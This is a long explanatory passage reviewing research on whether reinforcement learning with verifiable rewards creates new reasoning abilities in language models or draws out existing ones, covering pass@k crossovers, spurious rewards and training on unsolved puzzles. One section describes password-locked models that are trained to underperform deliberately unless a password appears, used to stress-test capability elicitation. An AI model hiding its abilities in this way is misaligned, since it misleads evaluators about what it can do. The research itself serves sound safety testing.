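The verifier marks an answer wrong if it hits the token limit before reaching a result. Base models often write longer or less disciplined working than their trained versions, so the same limit can cost them more. Yang measured this for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained by reinforcement learning from a base model that had itself learned from the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The 1,000 problems were the same throughout:

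| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 points (k = 64) | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | No |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | Yes |

At the lowest limit, the trained model seems to gain 19 points and lose nothing. With a higher limit, the gain shrinks to less than half that and a loss appears, so much of the original gain came from finishing within the limit.

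Token limits can also distort the comparison against the trained models. On programming problems, a limit of 2,000 tokens cut off 50% of the base model's answers and between 61% and 82% of those from two trained models. Both trained models scored below the base model at every k up to 64, although both had scored above it at k = 1 with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

Failing to end an answer has the same effect as a tight token limit. The smallest Qwen2.5 model in the test, with 1.5 billion parameters, didn't finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version led it by 26 points at k = 1 and by 38 at k = 128. A large part of this lead may come from learning to end an answer, although a lead that grows with k can suggest new abilities.

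Token limits probably don't explain the crossovers in the larger Qwen models that Yue and colleagues tested. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off fewer than 2% of those base models' answers, and Yue and colleagues allowed twice that length.

### A cleaner test

To avoid these flaws, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer. Each model had 128 attempts per problem, and Yang chose the method of analysis before sampling began. All four trained models started from base models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One of them, ProRL-1.5B, came from the long training recipe mentioned earlier.

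| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Problems only the base model solved | Problems only the trained model solved | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | 33 | 12 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | 33 | 11 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | 14 | 22 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | 22 | 21 | No |

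(The numbers of problems that only the trained model solved follow from the other figures, because the lead at k = 128 is the difference between the two counts divided by 1,060.)

Both models with 1.5 billion parameters fall behind, starting somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. There isn't enough evidence that either model with 7 billion parameters falls behind, though a loss might appear beyond 128 attempts. Size might explain the difference, but the four models also differ in their training data and methods.

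The two columns of counts show that every trained model lost some problems and gained others, including the two that fell behind overall. Some of these changes are luck, since two identical models would each solve a few problems that the other missed. But luck would make the two counts roughly equal, so it can't easily explain a split of 33 to 12. The gains don't prove that training created an ability, because the base model may solve those problems too rarely for a success to show up in 128 attempts.

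### Equal difficulty, opposite outcomes

Yang finds that a problem's difficulty for the base model predicts the effect of training much less well than a simple account of sharpening suggests. In that account, training helps on problems on one side of a difficulty threshold and hurts on those on the other. The base model solved each of two AIME24 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. If its success rate on the second problem had stayed the same, the chance of 128 failures in a row would have been less than one in a million. Yang found similar divergence in all 20 comparisons, including some in programming.

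This spread can produce a crossover even when training helps on average. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 10% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 1% to 5%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model almost certainly solves one and never solves the other, so average pass@256 falls from 92% to about 50%.

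Yang calls a problem locked if the base model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. In the comparisons where the curves crossed, locked problems made up 2% to 3% of the total. Removing them turns the trained models' deficit into a lead, but this follows by arithmetic, since these problems are the losses. More than 99% of the models' answers to locked problems ended normally, and a check found no correct answers that the verifier had missed. On the 1,060 problems, a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the attempts at locked problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained models could still solve.

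One of the locked problems requires a correction for overlapping regions. The correct answer is 179/250, but a simpler calculation gives 89/125. The trained model identified the overlap in its working, then dismissed it and answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts.

Giving the model part of a correct solution helped little. On nine locked problems, Yang gave ProRL's model the opening of a correct solution from the base model and had it continue. With 128 tokens, the model never reached the right answer. With 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution, it succeeded 17% of the time, and five of the nine problems remained unsolved.

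Some locked problems can still be solved with more attempts. In an earlier test of ProRL's model with a 16,000-token limit, 22 problems were locked. After 4,352 attempts at each, the model had solved nine of them; correct answers to those had become rare but not impossible. The other 13 were still unsolved, so the success rate on any one of them is probably below 0.07%.

### Why a model locks onto a wrong answer

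The ideal formula from the theory of selection can't explain these losses, because with rewards of 1 and 0 it never lowers the chance of a correct answer. Yang uses a more general version that also raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which makes likely outputs more likely whether they are right or wrong. The effect on the chance of a correct answer then depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

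If a base model gets each of two problems right 10% of the time, sharpening its answer distribution can affect them very differently. On the first problem, its wrong attempts are spread evenly over 90 different answers, with 1% each. On the second, they all give the same answer. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the success rate on the first problem to 53% and lowers it on the second to about 1%. Rewarding correct answers counteracts the drop, but only when the samples include a correct answer. This explanation fits about half of the locked problems, where the repeated wrong answer was also the base model's most common one. In the other half, the trained model repeated a different wrong answer.

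*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers a related explanation for what it calls pass@k inversion, where pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k falls. The losses should occur mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the shared parameters, so the model can lose the rare solution before training has rewarded it often enough to keep it.

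Zhou's remedy is to sample eight answers from the unchanged base model before training on a problem. If at least one is correct, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, training on that problem only penalises movement away from the base model. On a set of held-out competition problems, averaged over three training runs, Zhou reports:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
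| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the remedy | 29.0% | 73.0% |

These figures need independent confirmation. The paper reports that ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 of the rarely solved problems but only 201 problems overall. These can't both be counts from the same set of problems. Its scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal on two benchmarks, at both k = 1 and k = 256, although Zhou describes a longer training run with larger batches and presents the scores as new measurements.

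The mechanism is still plausible, but Zhou's simplified model of it ties the outcome too strictly to the starting success rate. In the model, training leads to the correct solution if that rate is above a threshold and to a wrong one if it is below. Two problems that both start at 14 in 128 should then end up the same way, but Yang's data show that they need not. Chance in the early samples and interference from other problems could both lead to different outcomes for equally hard problems.

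Another remedy, from Xu and colleagues, relies mainly on penalising wrong answers. It also gives larger rewards to correct answers that are rare within a group, and little reward where the model already succeeds. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of all the others, including uncommon correct ones, whereas repeatedly rewarding a common solution tends to make those less likely. Xu and colleagues report better pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks. A penalty on wrong answers seems especially well suited to locked problems, where standard GRPO has no correct answer to learn from.

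### Training on solutions from elsewhere

Yue and colleagues view distillation more favourably because of a test in which they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version scored clearly higher than the base model at every value of k.

Publicly released models differ in too many ways to show which part of their training matters, so Yang trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four with GRPO for 100 updates on 8,000 problems. Three differed in the number of answers sampled per problem, and the fourth had a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. Yang trained the fifth with supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions to 1,405 of the same problems.

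The test used 3,000 new problems and up to 4,096 attempts on the hardest 700. This many attempts were needed because smaller samples can't predict results for much larger numbers of attempts. If a model's success rate is 1 in 1,000 on one problem and 1 in 100,000 on another, it will usually solve neither in 256 attempts. In 4,096 attempts, it has a 98% chance of solving the first and a 4% chance of solving the second. When Yang used the results from 256 attempts to forecast those at 4,096, the best estimates had the wrong sign for one GRPO version and for the fine-tuned model.

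With one attempt per problem, GRPO did better than supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO version with groups of eight gained 23 points over the base model, and the fine-tuned model gained 12. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model between 178 and 234 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, where they trailed by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The fine-tuned model never fell behind the base model, and at 4,096 attempts it led by 24 problems.

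The GRPO deficits are small, and only the version with groups of eight meets Yang's full criterion for a crossover. At k = 4,096, the uncertainty range for each of the four GRPO versions includes zero, while the fine-tuned model's lead is statistically supported. The runs were also short, with at least 17 times fewer updates than DeepScaleR or ProRL.

The variety of answers changed as these curves suggest. In 256 attempts at a problem, the base model gave about 18 different final answers on average, the fine-tuned model about 9, and the GRPO versions about 4. GRPO's narrower range helps when the most common answer is right, but makes extra attempts nearly useless when it is wrong.

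However, supervised fine-tuning had the advantage of reference solutions from outside the model, like the DeepSeek-R1 solutions in the distillation experiment, while the GRPO versions learned only from their own answers and the verifier's feedback. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the extra information. Testing a version fine-tuned on the base model's own correct answers would help separate the two.

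## Experiments that reveal abilities a model already has

A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row under one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one marking rule may succeed if any of these changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a base model scored 39.6% on GSM8K when it saw only the questions, and 74.8% when the prompt also contained a few worked examples. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 76.0% without examples. Comparing the two models only on bare questions would attribute the 36-point gain to training, although worked examples in the prompt could have produced nearly all of it. The examples helped much less on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where they raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%.

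Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, so a prompt for translating French words can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

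By this definition, it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt. One success is enough to prove that it has the ability, as long as the method didn't teach the model that ability.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models, so they knew the abilities were there. They fine-tuned a capable model on examples that showed good answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The resulting "password-locked" model answers well only with the password. In the programming task, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion when the password was missing. The team then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

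In tasks that call for long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the example must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Examples from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

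The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, an older model that often made mistakes, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but worse than it was with the password, no matter how many examples it was given. An evaluator who didn't know about the password would have mistaken that lower score for the limit of the model's ability.

The team also tried a selection loop with no good examples. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model answered 640 problems once each, and the team trained it on the best 64 answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated was very poor. All 64 selected answers can be correct if the locked model is right at least 10% of the time, but if it is right only 1% of the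 time, about 6 are correct and the other 58 are wrong answers picked at random. When the team locked a model into producing random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

Training results can mislead both sides of the dispute. In programming, reinforcement learning turned a poor performer into a good one, and someone who saw only the scores before and after might have mistaken this for a new ability. In mathematics, the training loop failed even though the model already had the ability, so a failure to improve doesn't show that a model lacks an ability.

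Greenblatt and colleagues had specifically trained the good behaviour into their models, which may have made it easier to unlock than an ability that pretraining happened to leave hidden. They tested part of this concern on tiny models that learned a toy task from scratch with the lock already in place. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, though the number was still small. The experiments therefore don't show how many examples it would take to bring out an ability that pretraining left hidden.

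### Rewards that carry no information about the answer

If a model gets better at mathematics when its rewards have nothing to do with correctness, the rewards can't have taught it the mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

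| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance alone (each response had a 50% chance) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 points |

The random reward is the clearest case because it carried no information about which answers were right. Rewards for wrong answers still carried some information, because many of those answers may have been close to the right ones and reached through mostly sound reasoning.

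The same rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families. Llama models stayed about the same or got worse under at least some of these rewards, and OLMo models made large gains only when rewarded for correct answers. Researchers have offered several partly compatible explanations for the difference.

One explanation is that random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards push answers down as much as up, and the pushes should cancel out. But GRPO also uses clipping, which blocks further movement once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, while still allowing movement back. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show why this favours likely tokens. For a token that starts at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the effect is balanced.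 For a token that starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so clipping restrains only falls and likely tokens drift upwards. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they make clipping their main explanation.

Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence that announced a Python solution raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with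 21.4 from random rewards. The same sentence cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code can't explain all the gains, however, because rewarding wrong answers still improved Qwen's MATH-500 score when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response that used Python.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the MATH-500 test problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. When they gave the model the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. If the researchers are right, random rewards made Qwen better at producing answers it had memorized.

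Results on newer problems support this. On a 2025 competition held after the model's training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. But the model kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling final answers. It may have remembered methods as well as answers. The code and memory explanations overlap, because some of the model's answers to incomplete questions also contained Python.

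To test the memory explanation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions at random, so that no model could have seen them. Rewards for accuracy improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, while random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain. The new test changed the type of problem as well as removing the chance of memorisation, so the team goes too far in concluding that it rules out general mathematical strength as the reason for the earlier gains. A habit that helps with competition problems may not help with long calculations.

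They also report that rewards for accuracy took the model past its starting limit, which they set at the best of 16 attempts by the base model. Sharpening alone could do this. One ideal round at β = 0.2 raises a success rate from 1% to 60%, whereas 16 attempts at a 1% success rate have only a 15% chance of including a success.

Later papers disagree in a similar way. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also argues that its training problems were not in Qwen's data, because the published list of Qwen's sources doesn't include them.

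Part of the gain may come from the prompt format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen base models score much lower when questions are in the official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only brings the models back to their scores without it. Even prompts with irrelevant content can have large effects. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page on the same experiments, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from a "spurious prompt" alone.

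All these explanations attribute the random-reward gains to something the model already had before training, whether a method, a memory or an answer in the wrong format. They don't necessarily explain the gains from rewarding correct answers, which were 7.7 points larger on MATH-500 and clearly larger on the 2025 competition. With that reward, the model used code more at first, then less as it became more accurate in ordinary language. This could still be elicitation, but random rewards didn't reproduce it.

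### Better answers without reward training

A more direct way to show that a base model has an ability is to get the answers from it without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) change only how they sample from the model. They aim to sharpen the model's distribution over complete answers by raising each answer's probability to a power, as in the self-judgement that Huang and colleagues studied.

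This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A, it might continue in any of six equally likely ways, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. After B, there is only one continuation, so that complete answer has a probability of 40%. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens favours A, by 69% to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers takes the continuations into account and favours B, by 73% to 27%.

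Calculating these probabilities for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du use a standard approximation, Markov chain Monte Carlo. It repeatedly proposes changes to a draft and randomly accepts or rejects them, with odds that favour more probable drafts. They report that a single answer from this procedure is about as accurate as one from a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes more accurate. The procedure uses no training and no verifier, only extra computation for each answer, so the correct answers it finds must come from the base model. Like any such sharpening, it makes a wrong answer more likely when the model already strongly favours it.

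Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, search among models instead of answers. Their method, RandOpt, makes thousands of copies of a pretrained model, each with small random changes to its parameters. It tests every copy on some training problems, keeps the best (typically 50) and answers each new question by a vote among them. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) measures the compute used by the search as the number of copies times the number of problems. With 5,000 copies and 200 problems, the search generates a million answers, and every later question takes 50 more.

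With equal computation for training, RandOpt matched or beat GRPO and other standard methods in most of Gan and Isola's tests, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Much of RandOpt's advantage came from voting, since the standard methods usually had only one attempt per question. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, GRPO and two other methods reached about 79% when they also had 50 votes, while a RandOpt run with 2,000 copies of the same model reached 70%. Some gains remained without voting at test time. When Gan and Isola trained one small Qwen model on answers from its 50 best copies, its GSM8K score rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the copies achieved by voting.

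RandOpt can take very little information from its training problems. It changes copies of a model at random and uses the problems only to choose which copies to keep. There are about 2^400 ways to choose 50 copies out of 5,000, so the choice can carry at most about 400 bits, the equivalent of about 50 characters of plain text. That is far too little to teach a model arithmetic from nothing, so nearly all of the skill must come from pretraining. Untrained models and the very small GPT-2 gained almost nothing from RandOpt, while random changes helped more often in larger pretrained models.

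On some tasks, most of the random changes to the parameters improved accuracy. Gan and Isola suggest that this may partly explain why training with random rewards works, since it also moves the parameters and a move in almost any direction might help. They think it unlikely that the random changes merely undo deliberate underperformance like that of a password-locked model, because RandOpt also improved an OLMo model whose training data and methods are public and include nothing meant to make it underperform.

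Some of the gains came from correcting the format of answers rather than from better reasoning. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on GSM8K reached 86.7%. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems where the base model had the right answer in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong. RandOpt had 50 votes on each of those problems, so the base model might have solved many of them with more attempts.

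RandOpt also reveals abilities that a model "already has" only in a loose sense, because it finds them in models with slightly different parameters, and the original model might almost never produce the same answers. Gan and Isola do not settle how far the method can go beyond the base model's abilities, and they note that its gains level off as the number of copies and the size of the model increase.

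### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Du and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all its later versions together, which let them follow the same features through reinforcement learning.

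In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the changes were small and mostly in the last layers. The features that grew stronger responded mainly to line breaks, arithmetic signs and the symbols that mark off formulas, while those that weakened responded more to the content of the problem. The team then artificially strengthened the first group in the base model:

| Model | Right and in the required format | Right in any format |
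|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Base model with strengthened features | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% |

Most of the measured gain from this short training run came from changes in how the model presented its answers. The confidence intervals are about as wide as a test of 120 problems would produce, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance.

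A second test used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it chose the most likely token at each step, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

The base model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average, so they were not very hard for it. The sample of 29 problems also gives little evidence about rare exceptions. Even if 10% of such problems were impossible for the base model, a sample of that size would include none of them about 5% of the time.

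Longer training produced a larger gain. Du and colleagues found that a falling learning rate, which makes each update smaller, had caused an early plateau. When they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy counting correct answers in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. They call this a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. If the test again had 120 problems, the gain is 13 problems. On that assumption, and treating the two scores as independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

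"Genuine" here means that the gain went beyond formatting. The base model might still have been able to solve the additional problems, since sharpening could produce an increase from 30.0% to 40.8% in single attempts. The 29-problem test can't settle this because it used another model. Du and colleagues conclude that short reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities by changing how the model sets out its work, while longer training can also modestly improve reasoning if the model has room to improve.

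### Why some elicited gains do not make all gains elicitation

Two methods can reach the same score by solving different problems. Suppose a base model solves 50 of 100 problems, and better sampling and reinforcement learning each raise the total to 70. The 20 extra problems could be the same or completely different. To show that a gain came from elicitation, researchers have to check the problems one by one, as Du and colleagues did with their 29. They would also need to do this for long training runs and for problems that the base model rarely solves, where new abilities are most likely to appear.

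An experiment that fails to elicit an ability is no more conclusive. Du and colleagues identified a group of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic, and disabling them cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. But activating the same features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had gained in that comparison. The base model may have lacked something, or the researchers may have activated the features in the wrong way. They suggest that the calculation depends on activity that the trained model keeps up throughout its answer, and that a fixed adjustment can't reproduce this activity.

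The claim that every gain is elicitation can also become impossible to refute. If success after light training always counts as proof that the model already had the ability, no successful training could ever count as creating one. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem because they had hidden the abilities themselves, so they knew the model had them. To show that training created a skill, researchers need to be equally certain that the model lacked it beforehand, which requires controlling what the model learned earlier.

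## Training on problems the starting model never solves

If training can create abilities, the effect should be easiest to see on problems that the base model never solves. These are also the hardest problems to train on, because selection loops train on successful attempts and the base model produces none.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group, so a group in which every answer fails gives no signal. The same happens when every answer succeeds, but by then the model has little left to learn from the problem. For a group of G independent answers with success rate p, the chance of no signal is

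(1 − p)^G + p^G,

as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves. With groups of eight, the waste grows quickly as problems get harder:

| Success rate per answer | Groups with no signal | Groups needed for one with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | about 2 |
| 1% | 92% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 99.92% | 1,250 |

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds that models do worse at points in training where every attempt fails in a larger share of groups (a correlation of −0.86). Part of this correlation arises simply because weaker models fail more problems, so it doesn't measure how much the missing training signal lowers performance.

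One remedy is to give partial credit. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) trains models to write fast programs for graphics chips. The starting success rate is about 6%, so 61% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and give no training signal. The paper therefore also rewards programs that fail the task but compile.

Another remedy is to give the model the opening of a reference solution and let it continue, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) does. Longer openings nearly always raise the success rate, so the trainer can choose a length at which some attempts succeed and others fail. Like the hints in Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiment, the opening adds information that the model didn't produce.

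The third remedy changes the scoring. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) traces the problem to subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score, and proposes a fixed score of +1 for every correct answer and −1 for every wrong one. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then lowers the probability of all of them, which on average raises the chance of a correct answer. But the probability removed from a wrong answer goes mostly to other wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and training eliminates a wrong answer that had a probability of 10%. If that 10% is divided among the remaining answers in proportion to their probabilities, the correct answer rises to only about 1.1 in 1,000,000.

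### Puzzles in an invented language

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to train a model on puzzles it had never solved. They adapted the puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape marked with a sequence of colours. A factory can use only two kinds of working part. Pullers remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot according to that colour, while painters add a colour at the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the model must write a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red.

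The pretraining data almost certainly contained no solutions to these puzzles in this form. The team invented both the puzzles and the text language for describing factories, and the game's own solutions existed only as images on old websites. The prompt explains the language and gives one short example.

The method behind a HAS solution is much more ordinary. A factory can find a sequence by tracking how much of it has matched so far, which is a standard design in computer science called a finite-state machine. One of the base model's failed attempts, printed by the team, proposes this design but leaves out the labels that the language requires for pullers. It also rejects a tape at the first colour that doesn't fit, so even with the labels corrected it would wrongly reject red-blue-red-red-red. The trained model's factory for the same puzzle instead returns to the right earlier stage and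 continues. In this example, at least, training taught the model to carry out a familiar method in an unfamiliar language.

The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles from the HAS family and solved none. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 other HAS puzzles with GRPO, producing 768 programs per step (16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles), and compared three rewards:

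| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| The share of tests passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| The share of tests first, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then a rapid rise to nearly 100% |

The model trained in two phases solved all 100 test puzzles.

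Partial credit was not enough by itself, probably because a program can pass many tests without coming close to a solution. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is correct. But the warm-up changed the model enough that it started producing complete solutions, which the stricter reward could then select. This is the staged selection described earlier, with the individual tests as the intermediate steps.

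### The long plateau

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking". Researchers first used the word for small networks that memorise their training examples and, much later, abruptly start to generalise. Here, the jump was in success on the training puzzles themselves. Sun and colleagues interpret it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy.

A plateau followed by a jump can also arise without a sudden discovery. If 0.01% of programs are correct and each training step samples 768 programs, only about one step in 13 includes a correct one. If each success raises the success rate by the same proportion, successes become more frequent as the rate rises, and growth accelerates. Going from 0.01% to 0.02% would then take about as long as going from 0.02% to nearly 100%, so almost the entire process would look flat on a chart. The team's training curves don't show whether this or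 a sudden discovery happened. To find out, the team would need to track when the parts of a correct solution first appeared and how quickly each spread.

Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family on the HAS puzzles, and with the Qwen model on REGEX, a family of puzzles about matching more general patterns. In the REGEX run, performance later collapsed when training continued.

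They also tried two ways to shorten the plateau. Saving successful programs and adding up to three of them to later groups for the same puzzle made the jump come earlier, although the model then took longer to reach full accuracy. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue its answer also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often repeated its original solution despite the feedback.

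### When the stages fail

An easier task can replace partial credit, but only if it teaches something the target task requires. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic puzzle families, then on one of two about equally difficult intermediate families, and finally on HAS. REGEX, one of the intermediate families, requires a factory that recognises a pattern, while the other, COMPR, requires one that reads the tape as a binary number and compares it with a threshold. The model trained on REGEX almost completely mastered HAS, while the one trained on COMPR stayed at a low success rate.

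Partial credit also failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and no program passed them all. Painters can add colours only at the end of the tape. To put blue-red in front of a tape of reds and blues, the factory can paint yellow, blue and red at the end, move colours one at a time from the front to the back until it reaches the yellow marker, and then remove the marker. The tests check only the finished tape, so a program that paints the marker but lacks the loop probably scores no better than one with neither. PREPEND may therefore lack the separately rewarded steps used in the staged-selection arithmetic.

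Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing programs that predict where an object bouncing inside a polygon will be. The base model sometimes solved the easiest versions, so it needed no warm-up. After 300 steps on 6,000 easy problems, the model solved 70–85% of new problems at the same level, 50–75% at the next, 15–50% at medium difficulty and under 10% at the hard level. It also did well on some problems that combined features it had trained on separately.

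The model failed almost completely on scenes arranged so that the object repeats the same path forever. A fully general simulator would handle these scenes too, so the failure suggests that the model's programs were less general than their other scores imply. A change in the prompt's format may also have contributed. None of these tests shows how far an ability transfers when the base model's observed success rate was zero. The HAS result covers only new sequences within the same family of puzzles.

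### What zero successes can rule out

The obvious objection is that zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't mean zero probability. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails a puzzle n times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is 2.3% after 128 failures and 1.2% after 256. A model with a 2.3% success rate on a puzzle would solve it at least once in 31% of groups of 16 attempts, so ordinary GRPO could still learn from it.

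The HAS test is much stronger because the base model failed all 100 puzzles, with 12,800 failed attempts in total. That limits its average success rate to about 0.023%, which rules out a rate near 2% on HAS puzzles in general. A single puzzle could still have a rate of 2.3% if the other 99 had rates of zero.

Ideal selection could work from a starting success rate as low as 0.023%, so the jump from 0 to 100% doesn't prove that the base model had only a negligible chance of writing a correct program. Ruling out a success rate of 1 in 1,000,000 would take about 3 million failed attempts, roughly four times as many programs as the model writes in 1,000 training steps.

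The failed run with the all-or-nothing reward is better evidence than the base model's score of zero. It used the same model, puzzles and tests, and it made no progress. Whatever the base model's true success rate, selecting only complete solutions didn't improve the model in that run, while training with partial credit did. This supports the practical claim that, in Li and Liu's terms, the training made HAS solutions accessible within a budget that had previously produced none. It doesn't show that the model learned every part of those solutions during training, and the failed attempt with the right design suggests that it already had some of them.

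### Longer training

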